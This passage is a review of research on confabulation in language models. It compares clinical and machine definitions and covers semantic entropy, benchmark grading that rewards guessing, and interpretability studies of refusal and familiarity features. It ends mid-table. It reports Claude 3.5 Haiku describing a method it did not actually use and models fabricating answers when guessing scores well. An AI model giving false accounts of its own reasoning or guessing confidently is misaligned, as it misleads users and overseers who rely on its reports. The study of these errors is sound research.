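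Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the total number of parameters matters less than the number a model uses at any one time. They base this on Llama 4, the largest of the six models, which uses only part of its network for each token and did no better than smaller models on several measures. But Llama 4 is the only model of its type among the six, and it comes from a different generation than Llama 3.3, so the explanation is little more than a guess. All six models were also at least a year and a half old by late 2026, and newer ones may track sources better.

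The study shows that some models lose track of who said what. This is a problem in long conversations, where a chatbot might invent a figure and later attribute it to the user. But the study doesn't show that poor source memory causes models to invent figures, because the researchers asked the models to invent words. Johnson's comparison of patients is also a reason for caution, since people can be bad at judging sources without confabulating. Lost sources are also easier to recover for a model than for a patient, because ordinary software can search the transcript and report who used a word first.

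### Invented reasons

Doctors also use "confabulation" for errors that aren't false memories. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* includes Capgras syndrome, in which patients misidentify people they know, among confabulations, although psychiatrists usually class it as a delusion. The use of the word for invented reasons comes from research on split-brain patients.

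Surgeons used to treat some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. After this surgery, what a patient sees on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this explanation, had received no information about the snow, so the explanation could not have been based on the real reason he chose the shovel.

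This kind of confabulation requires only one process that produces an action and another that explains it without access to the cause, so it can occur without autobiographical memory. Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost pair from a row of identical stockings but said they chose it for its quality.

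Anthropic researchers described a comparable case in 2025. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that it ends in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

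The likely reason is that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training rewarded whatever internal process gave the right total, but it learned its explanations from text in which people describe the school method. Like the split-brain patient's account, Claude's is plausible but gives the wrong cause. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because "How did you do that?" can also be a request for a method the user could follow, and the school method is a good answer to that request.

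The case is useful for classifying errors because a rater who checked Claude's response only against a source text or facts about the world would miss the error. The sum is right, and the method Claude described does give 95. The explanation is false only as an account of what happened inside the model, so the rater would have to compare it with the model's activations. Asking for a more detailed explanation might only produce a longer description of the school method.

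Another Anthropic experiment from 2025 connects invented reasons with reality monitoring. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude typically said the word was an accident. When they also added the activation pattern for that word to Claude's processing of the earlier text, Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes gave a reason for choosing it. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word suited the conversation.

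## Two conflicting definitions of confabulation in language models

Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without it remembering the earlier attempts, which no doctor can do with a patient. Two groups have used this to define confabulation by how a model's answer changes when they ask again. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-wrote both papers, but their definitions conflict on some of the most common patterns of error.

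### Wrong and arbitrary answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, the number that determines the random draws in sampling. In one example, a model was asked for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant.

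The definition excludes misconceptions that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time, false statements that it makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A user may not be able to tell these errors from confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues think they have different mechanisms from confabulations and need separate treatment.

To detect confabulations, they ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", should count as one. A second language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question.

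The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers s that express it:

p(c) = Σ p(s), for every answer s in cluster c

The quantity −ln p(c) measures how surprising it would be to get that meaning. It is zero for a meaning that is certain to come up, and it grows as the meaning becomes rarer. Weighting each meaning's surprise by its probability gives the average surprise, which is the semantic entropy:

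H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers estimate H from a sample. The simplest version takes p(c) to be the share of sampled answers that fall in cluster c. Suppose ten answers split into clusters of five, three and two. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0. If all ten mean different things, H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Entropy calculated from exact wordings would also be 2.30 if the model worded one correct answer ten different ways, so the answers need to be clustered by meaning.

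The formula takes no account of whether any answer is true. Ten identical false answers score zero, just as ten identical correct ones do.

### Results in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five question sets that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google search queries and school mathematics. They withheld any passages that came with the questions because the models made too few errors when given the passages. They sampled ten answers to each question.

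They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687. Showing the model some alternatives and then asking whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

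Farquhar and colleagues counted all wrong answers in this test, including consistent ones that their method can't detect. They infer from the method's success that confabulations are one of the main categories of error. That seems plausible for the models of the time, but we can't tell from an AUROC of 0.79 what share of the errors were arbitrary.

The method also raised false alarms when it split answers too finely. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers into separate clusters and flagged a confabulation.

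Longer texts must first be split into individual claims, because a model that writes someone's biography twice may cover the family in one version and the career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. Disagreement among these answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

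### Where semantic entropy stands in 2026

Semantic entropy has done much worse in recent comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same answers from newer models. The table gives the AUROC on question answering. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were, so it needs no repeated sampling.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
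|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Best detector that reads activations | 0.820 | 0.784 | 0.809 | 0.783 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on mathematics for both Llama models. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar result on a different set of questions, where semantic entropy alone scored 0.595. A detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.825.

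The new conditions were less favourable to semantic entropy than those of 2024. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of ten, and some of their questions were multiple-choice or came with a passage to read. Several of the detectors that read activations had also been trained on labelled examples from the same collections. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, so it should work better than those detectors on unfamiliar questions. But perplexity needs none either, and it outperformed semantic entropy on all four models with a fraction of the computation.

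Some of the weakness may come from how the method forms clusters. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that the result can depend on the order of the answers, because the method compares each new answer only with the first member of each cluster. Suppose the comparing model judges that answer A means the same as B, and B the same as C, but that A and C differ. If B comes first, all three answers join one cluster and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, C forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du instead let an answer belong partly to several clusters. They keep the 2024 definition of "confabulation", so it remains in use even though better detectors now exist.

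### Wrong under every test

Kim and colleagues, whose audit found four competing meanings of "hallucination", define confabulation by persistence. They ask each question in up to 30 other wordings that add no hints, with several different instructions and five sampling settings. If the model gets the original question wrong, the error receives one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under at least one combination of wording, instruction and setting.
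- It is expressed uncertainty if the model never answers correctly but at least once says it doesn't know or otherwise hedges.
- It is a confabulation if every answer is wrong and none is hedged.

Kim and colleagues base the labels on the premise that a rewording adds no information, so a model that answers one version correctly must already have had the fact. They checked that their rewordings didn't, on the whole, make the right answer more probable. If the model answers no version correctly, they suppose that it never learned the fact or can't retrieve it. They borrow the term "confabulation" for this case from the clinical idea of filling a gap in memory.

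### How people answer the Moses question

The term "semantic illusion" comes from experiments with people. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people say "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research, which the psychologists Erickson and Mattson began in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but participants still overlooked the false detail in 52.3 per cent of their answers to four such questions. When Erickson and Mattson put the false name first ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the statement was true, the figure fell to 26.5 per cent. People were more likely to accept names closely related to Noah's, and nobody accepted Nixon's.

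One explanation is that people compare only parts of a question with what they remember, and accept a rough match. Another is that they notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. The psychologists Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people notice the mistake and then overlook it, answering literally should be easier because it saves a step. But participants were faster and more accurate when told to ignore mistakes.

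Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false detail. Every question included the options "don't know" and "can't say", and "can't say" was the right answer to the faulty questions. The students still overlooked the false detail 49 per cent of the time. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers helped only slightly. Some of the 49 per cent may reflect ignorance, since a separate group from the same student population could supply the correct detail only about 70 per cent of the time.

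Kim and colleagues use the term "semantic illusion" much more broadly. Their questions were ordinary factual ones with no false detail to miss, so they resemble the Moses question only in that the person or model knows the answer and gets it wrong anyway. The Moses question may not even be a semantic illusion by their test, because replacing "Moses" with "Noah" would change the meaning and so isn't an allowed rewording. Under the same test, a model that answered "two" to every version that kept "Moses" would be confabulating.

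De Boer and colleagues list the Moses question under confabulation, but people who know about Noah have no gap in memory to fill. A study of patients also suggests that missing the wrong name in the Moses question differs from confabulating. In *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), patients and healthy people judged statements such as the one about Moses and the ark. All groups were more likely to accept a false name if it was closely related to the right one. Patients who confabulated and patients who didn't both had more trouble than healthy people with related names, but only those who confabulated were unusually likely to accept unrelated ones.

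It is normal for people to accept Moses, but accepting someone like Nixon is closer to a sign of confabulation. Researchers could run the same test on a model by varying the name, which would follow the clinical distinction more closely than rewording does.

### Three answer patterns under both definitions

Suppose three models each answer "Sydney" when first asked for the capital of Australia. A researcher then asks each model ten more times. None of them hedges, and rewording the question doesn't change the pattern of answers.

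| Pattern | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | Sydney 10 | 0 | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Varied wrong answers | Sydney 5, Melbourne 3, Perth 2 | 1.03 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes right | Sydney 5, Canberra 3, Melbourne 2 | 1.03 | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

The definitions agree only about the model whose wrong answers vary. Kim and colleagues would say that the model that always answers "Sydney" is confabulating, but Farquhar and colleagues would not, and other researchers would call its error a delusion. The model that is sometimes right matches the sotorasib example, which Farquhar and colleagues chose to illustrate confabulation. Kim and colleagues would call that example a semantic illusion if the model's original answer was G12D, and would not count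 it as an error if the original answer was G12C.

The two definitions lead to conflicting advice. On the 2024 definition, an engineer who wants to catch confabulations should check whether repeated answers agree. Kim and colleagues recommend that check for semantic illusions, which they define by inconsistency, and suggest reading the model's activations to deal with confabulations. Both recommendations may be sound, but an engineer who used one paper's definition of confabulation with the other's detection method would look for the wrong errors.

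Both groups attribute confabulation to missing knowledge, but both definitions also cover errors with other causes. A model that names the right drug target some of the time has probably learned something about the drug. A model might also answer "Sydney" every time because its training text contained that mistake, in which case it has, loosely speaking, a false belief rather than missing knowledge. De Boer and colleagues would call that model misinformed, so they agree with Farquhar and colleagues on this case.

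It is also unclear how much a single correct answer proves. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a 2016 paper in the philosophy of memory, argues that falsity shouldn't be part of the definition of confabulation, because the same faulty process can produce a true result. A patient who invents a breakfast of toast may really have had toast. Similarly, a model choosing between two similar mutants could easily name the right one by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation when there are many plausible answers and the model repeatedly gives the right one.

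### Which errors the methods correct

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions that the models had to answer from stored knowledge. Both models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the proportions may differ in larger models. The 14 methods didn't include semantic entropy, although some of them also compare repeated answers.

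Seven of the methods rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. They corrected 3.9 per cent of the confabulations they flagged and 29.5 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged. They detected the two kinds of error at similar rates, at least when the instructions didn't invite the model to admit ignorance, missing 34 per cent of confabulations and 36 per cent of semantic illusions. They gave their highest warning scores to hedged answers, which least need a warning because they already contain one.

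Methods that bring in outside knowledge did best on confabulations, correcting about 20 per cent of those they flagged. That is surprisingly low if confabulations come from missing facts, which these methods are supposed to supply. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't include the fact the model lacked. One could test this by giving the model a document that states the answer. If missing knowledge is the cause, this should correct nearly all the confabulations.

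### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. They first used three instructions that asked only for a short answer, then added a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Label | Three answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

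Most of the confabulations evidently occurred because the models were not invited to admit ignorance. Instructions such as "Output only the answer" discourage hedging, so the models would probably confabulate less than 36 per cent of the time in ordinary use. The 4 per cent that remained even when the models were invited to admit ignorance were harder to detect, and the uncertainty-based methods missed half of them.

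The drop is partly due to the labelling rule, because a single "I don't know" under any combination stops an error from counting as a confabulation, even if the model answers confidently and wrongly under all the others. The table also can't show how many correct answers would be lost under the new instruction. If a model answers a question correctly under one combination and says "I don't know" under the rest, the error still counts as a semantic illusion.

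Many patients who confabulate say "I don't know" without being invited to when they are asked the questions that Dalla Barba and La Corte describe, which hardly anyone could answer. Inviting patients to say it might still reduce their false answers in conversation, but it probably wouldn't stop them from acting on false ideas. For a closer comparison with the models, researchers could ask the same patients the same questions with and without the invitation.

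The healthy students still made many errors on Moses-type questions when offered "can't say" and "don't know" as answers, and the share of semantic illusions in models didn't fall either. But the result for models follows from the definition of a semantic illusion, because an extra instruction can only add chances to answer correctly, which can create semantic illusions but never remove one.

### The charge of circularity

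If a confabulation is defined as an error that no rewording or resampling corrects, then the failure of methods based on rewording and resampling simply follows from the definition. Kim and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that they used the rewordings only to assign labels, and that the methods they tested received only the original question. The gap also appeared in methods that don't reword anything, such as those that change how the model chooses its tokens.

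The reply shows that the result wasn't guaranteed, since a method could have corrected errors that no rewording had corrected, as the outside-knowledge methods sometimes did. However, the labels may measure only how difficult a question is for the model. Similarly, a teacher might let pupils retake a test ten times and find that tutoring helps most with the questions they got right on at least one retake. This would show that some questions are harder than others, but not that pupils make two kinds of mistake.

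A double dissociation like the one Schnider and colleagues found in patients would be better evidence. One remedy would have to work better on confabulations and another on semantic illusions. The 14 methods include no such pair, because even outside knowledge corrected semantic illusions more often than confabulations. The detection results come closer to a double dissociation. Methods that use the model's activations detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions, while methods that rely on the uncertainty a model expresses in words performed worst on confabulations. This suggests that the labels reflect more than difficulty, though each group contained only a few methods.

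### How many rewordings are enough

Kim and colleagues point out that trying more rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because later wrong answers don't cancel a correct one. They therefore treat the rate of confabulation as an upper limit on how often the model can't reach the right answer.

They recommend about ten rewordings. At that number, the labels agreed well with those from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8), although the ten came from the same 30, which makes some agreement inevitable. A rough calculation suggests that ten is on the low side. The typical semantic illusion in Llama gave way to a correct answer in only 13 per cent of rewordings. If each rewording is an independent chance, the probability that ten of them all fail is

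0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

so about a quarter of such errors would be labelled confabulations. With 30 rewordings, the figure falls below 2 per cent.

More rewordings also give a model more chances to guess correctly. If it doesn't know the answer and has a 5 per cent chance of guessing it each time, the probability of at least one correct answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40 per cent for ten attempts and 79 per cent for 30. Kim and colleagues found that the share of confabulations that turned into semantic illusions levelled off as they added rewordings, which counts against pure guessing as the main explanation. Requiring two or three correct answers instead of one would further reduce the effect of guessing.

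Sampling settings also affect the labels. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Kim and colleagues went no higher than 0.7 and suggest using a low temperature or always choosing the top-scoring token. If the model always chooses the top-scoring token, repeating a question normally gives the same answer, so an error that only resampling would correct is labeled a confabulation.

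Researchers could avoid choosing a word by reporting, for each question, the share of answers that are right and the semantic entropy of the wrong ones. Both are 0 for the model that always answers "Sydney". They are 0 and 1.03 for the model with varied wrong answers, and 0.3 and 0.60 for the model that is sometimes right.

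## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

The share of right answers and the semantic entropy of wrong ones are calculated from a model's outputs, so they don't explain why the model answers when it could say that it doesn't know. It does so partly because of how developers train and grade models, and partly because of what the network computes between the question and the first word of the answer.

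### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

They argue that such errors begin in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and would occur even if that text contained no falsehoods. To write true statements reliably, a model must in effect be able to tell them from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore use the model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. They test the classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and prove that, apart from some corrections that are usually small,

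share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements the classifier gets wrong

Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn from other people's birthdays. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the classifier can only guess, and it gets half the statements wrong. The formula then puts the model's error rate near 100 per cent. This matches the chance that a random date is wrong, which is 364 in 365.

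Kalai and colleagues estimate how many questions will be like this using Alan Turing's idea that the number of facts appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how many others the sample missed. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

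The theorem applies only to a model whose probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the training text, which is what pretraining aims for. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text badly. Developers can change the balance between predicting text and avoiding falsehoods after pretraining. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise declined to answer would never invent anything. They therefore need a separate explanation for why fabricated answers survive later training, and they point to how models are graded.

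Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right expects p points from guessing and none from declining, so it never loses by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

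p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is zero when p = t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points:

| Chance of being right | "I don't know" | Guess, no penalty | Guess, three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that grading shapes models is indirect. Kalai and colleagues surveyed how benchmarks award points, but they didn't train one model with the penalty and another without it, which would show how much grading matters. Kim and colleagues' results fit the argument, since far fewer errors persisted under every wording once an instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know".

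The theory also covers errors other than fabricated answers. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model rather than a missing fact, because a reasoning model from the same company counted correctly. They also list falsehoods in the training text as a source of error. So the theory explains why models produce plausible falsehoods in general, but gives no reason to sort them into clinical categories.

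### How a familiar name lets an answer through

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if every answer was wrong, and they left out the rest.

Sparse autoencoders revealed one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. The known-name feature responded to LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-name feature responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, *20 Angry Men*. Both features showed this pattern across all four subjects.

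They then steered the chat version of the smallest model (2 billion parameters) on 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model refused only some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

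The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature made them give less weight to known names too.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. According to the company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declines by default and answers only if something inhibits its reluctance. The process has four steps:

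1. The question activates features that lead to a refusal.
2. If the question contains a familiar name, features for known names become active as well.
3. These features inhibit the refusal, which leaves the model free to answer.
4. The model recalls the fact if it has stored it. If it hasn't, the prediction loop still produces a plausible continuation.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes the fabricated answer as a misfire, in which the model recognises a name but lacks the specific knowledge. The mechanism leads to four possible outcomes:

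| Name | Fact | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Missing | Refusal |
| Familiar | Stored | Correct answer |
| Familiar | Missing | Fabricated answer |
| Unfamiliar | Stored | Refusal of a question the model could have answered |

A review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name familiar enough to keep the model from refusing to answer, even when it lacks the fact. Anthropic's researchers also tested this mechanism on a fictional person, Michael Batkin. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude declined to answer questions about Batkin until the researchers injected signals of familiarity, and then it began to make things up.

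The Batkin case suggests that missing knowledge isn't enough to produce a fabricated answer. Claude had no facts about Batkin before or after the intervention, but it invented some only when the name seemed familiar. The interventions can't show how often this causes errors in ordinary use. The changes Ferrando and colleagues made, for instance, were about twice the size of the activations they were changing.

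### A model that answers by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found nearly the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Kazei asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that the training text probably contained, and the rest about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

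| Type of question | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. It refused only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The date, rather than a lack of knowledge alone, evidently prompted the refusals.

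Kazei trained a probe on a model's activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only information about the question. Kazei then pushed the activations towards or away from refusal just before the first word, using 30 questions of each type.

| Original answer | Result | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed towards refusal |
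|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Stays correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Qwen's refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When pushing the model's activations made a wrong answer begin this way, the model still went on to say something false about two-thirds of the time. Kazei got the same result by supplying those opening words without changing the activations. The push therefore seems to change little beyond the answer's opening. Pushing refusals the other way mostly produced fabricated answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

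A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features gave similar results. One feature was active in every refusal, and strengthening it alone made the model open with a refusal. Kazei searched for a comparable feature in the wrong answers and found only features for topics and phrasing. Kazei concludes that refusal has its own internal signal, while the model fabricates an answer by default when the fact is missing.

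This conclusion depends on a search of one layer with one autoencoder, which captured only about half of the variation in the activations. The other half could contain a signal for fabrication, and other models may have such a signal. In an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature responds to, for example, a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Researchers have also found features that predict when Whisper will produce words for silent audio.

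Kazei suspects that the default depends on what developers do after pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tended to get wrong, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training. But the three families differ in many other ways, so one would have to train the same model with and without that training to be sure.

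Kazei also groups Gemma 2 with Claude as a model that declines by default, but Ferrando and colleagues' results don't clearly support this. Gemma's refusals depended on an active feature for unknown names, and they fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's parameters so that it could no longer activate that feature. On this evidence, Gemma is more like Qwen, because it tends to answer when the signal to refuse is absent.

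### A failed check or no check

Several theories attribute confabulation in patients to a failure to check retrieved memories. Claude's errors are similar in that a safeguard switches off when it should stay on. The closest parallel may be Schnider's picture test, in which familiarity misleads patients who confabulate. In Claude, a familiar name can likewise trigger an answer even when the model lacks the relevant fact.

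These cases differ in two important ways. Claude's safeguard responds to the name in the question before there is any answer to check, whereas the patient in Moscovitch and Gilboa's theory fails to check a memory that has already come to mind. Also, nothing in Claude is damaged. The safeguard works as trained, but a name's familiarity is a crude guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact about the person or thing named.

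Qwen3-1.7B fits the comparison much less well, because it seems to have no check on obscure facts, and so none that could fail. Its behaviour is also less like that of the patients, who usually admit ignorance when asked a question hardly anyone could answer.

This difference affects how an engineer would fix the error. In a model like Claude, the engineer could try to make the safeguard depend on whether the model can recall the fact, not just on whether the name is familiar. In a model like Qwen, the engineer would first have to train in a safeguard. Someone who called both errors confabulation, and took that to mean a failed safeguard, would look for one in Qwen, which has no safeguard to fail.

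### Neurons that predict errors

If fabricated answers had a single cause, the same internal sign might accompany them whatever the question. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported something close to this in *H-Neurons*. A neuron here is a single unit in a network's feed-forward layers, and even a small model has hundreds of thousands of them. Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons were enough to predict its false answers in a variety of settings. Changing the activity of these neurons affected over-compliance, the model's tendency to go along with requests when it shouldn't. The neurons also predicted errors in models that had only been pretrained, which suggests that these neurons arise during pretraining.

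Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether such neurons predict errors in new domains. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For each model and domain, they trained a classifier that picks out a small set of neurons and applied it to the other five domains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models, where 0.5 is chance.

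| Classifier trained on | Same domain | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Computer code | 0.585 | 0.507 |
| All six | 0.783 | 0.563 |

The score fell substantially in all five models. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination in the machine-learning sense has no universal sign in the network and that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons.

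This goes further than their evidence, because they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The finance questions asked about the sentiment of a financial text, and the code questions asked whether a program had a security flaw. A model that answers either kind wrongly has made a misjudgement but hasn't invented anything.

The tasks also differ in format. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects need structured reasoning, but both sets are also multiple-choice, which could explain the result equally well. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored only 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. This could happen if the classifier had learned to detect a particular answer, such as "yes", that was usually wrong in one task and right in the other.

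*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens when only the subject changes. It uses three sets of short factual questions, drawn from general trivia, biomedicine and search engine queries. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers trained on one set scored between 0.63 and 0.87 on the others. The highest score came from applying the trivia classifier to biomedicine.

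Yet the three classifiers relied on largely different neurons. Each selected between four and ten, and no neuron appeared in all three selections. Cavus and colleagues explain this by showing that 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with others the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the method keeps one more or less arbitrarily, so two classifiers can pick different neurons and still detect the same thing.

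Their labels have problems too. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which excludes errors it makes only some of the time. They also counted refusals as wrong, so the classifiers may partly detect refusals.

Neurons that predict errors don't necessarily cause them. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched the neurons off, the error rate changed by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Cavus and colleagues found a statistically significant effect, but it made the model less accurate. Switching off the "hallucination neurons" lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent when they switched off random neurons. The effect Gao and colleagues found on compliance may still be real, since compliance is a different behaviour, but an engineer couldn't expect to remove false answers by switching these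 neurons off.

### Benchmarks that flatter detectors

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few features in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B appear to drive its false answers. If so, Gemma has the kind of feature that Kazei failed to find in Qwen. But much of the evidence comes from HaluEval, a dataset whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request. Features that respond to those answers may be detecting how ChatGPT writes when told to be wrong, rather than what Gemma does when it lacks a fact.

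In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) show how serious this problem can be. They tested 22 detection methods on six collections of true and false answers. In four collections, including HaluEval, the model under study receives a prompt that already contains a correct answer and a false one, instead of writing the answers itself. To measure how well wording alone separates true answers from false ones, they compared the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer, using nothing from inside any model. This comparison scored 0.98 on HaluEval.

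The table compares that score with three detectors tested on Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT and SAPLMA are classifiers trained on activations, using examples labelled true or false. SelfCheckGPT checks whether ten sampled answers contradict one another.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
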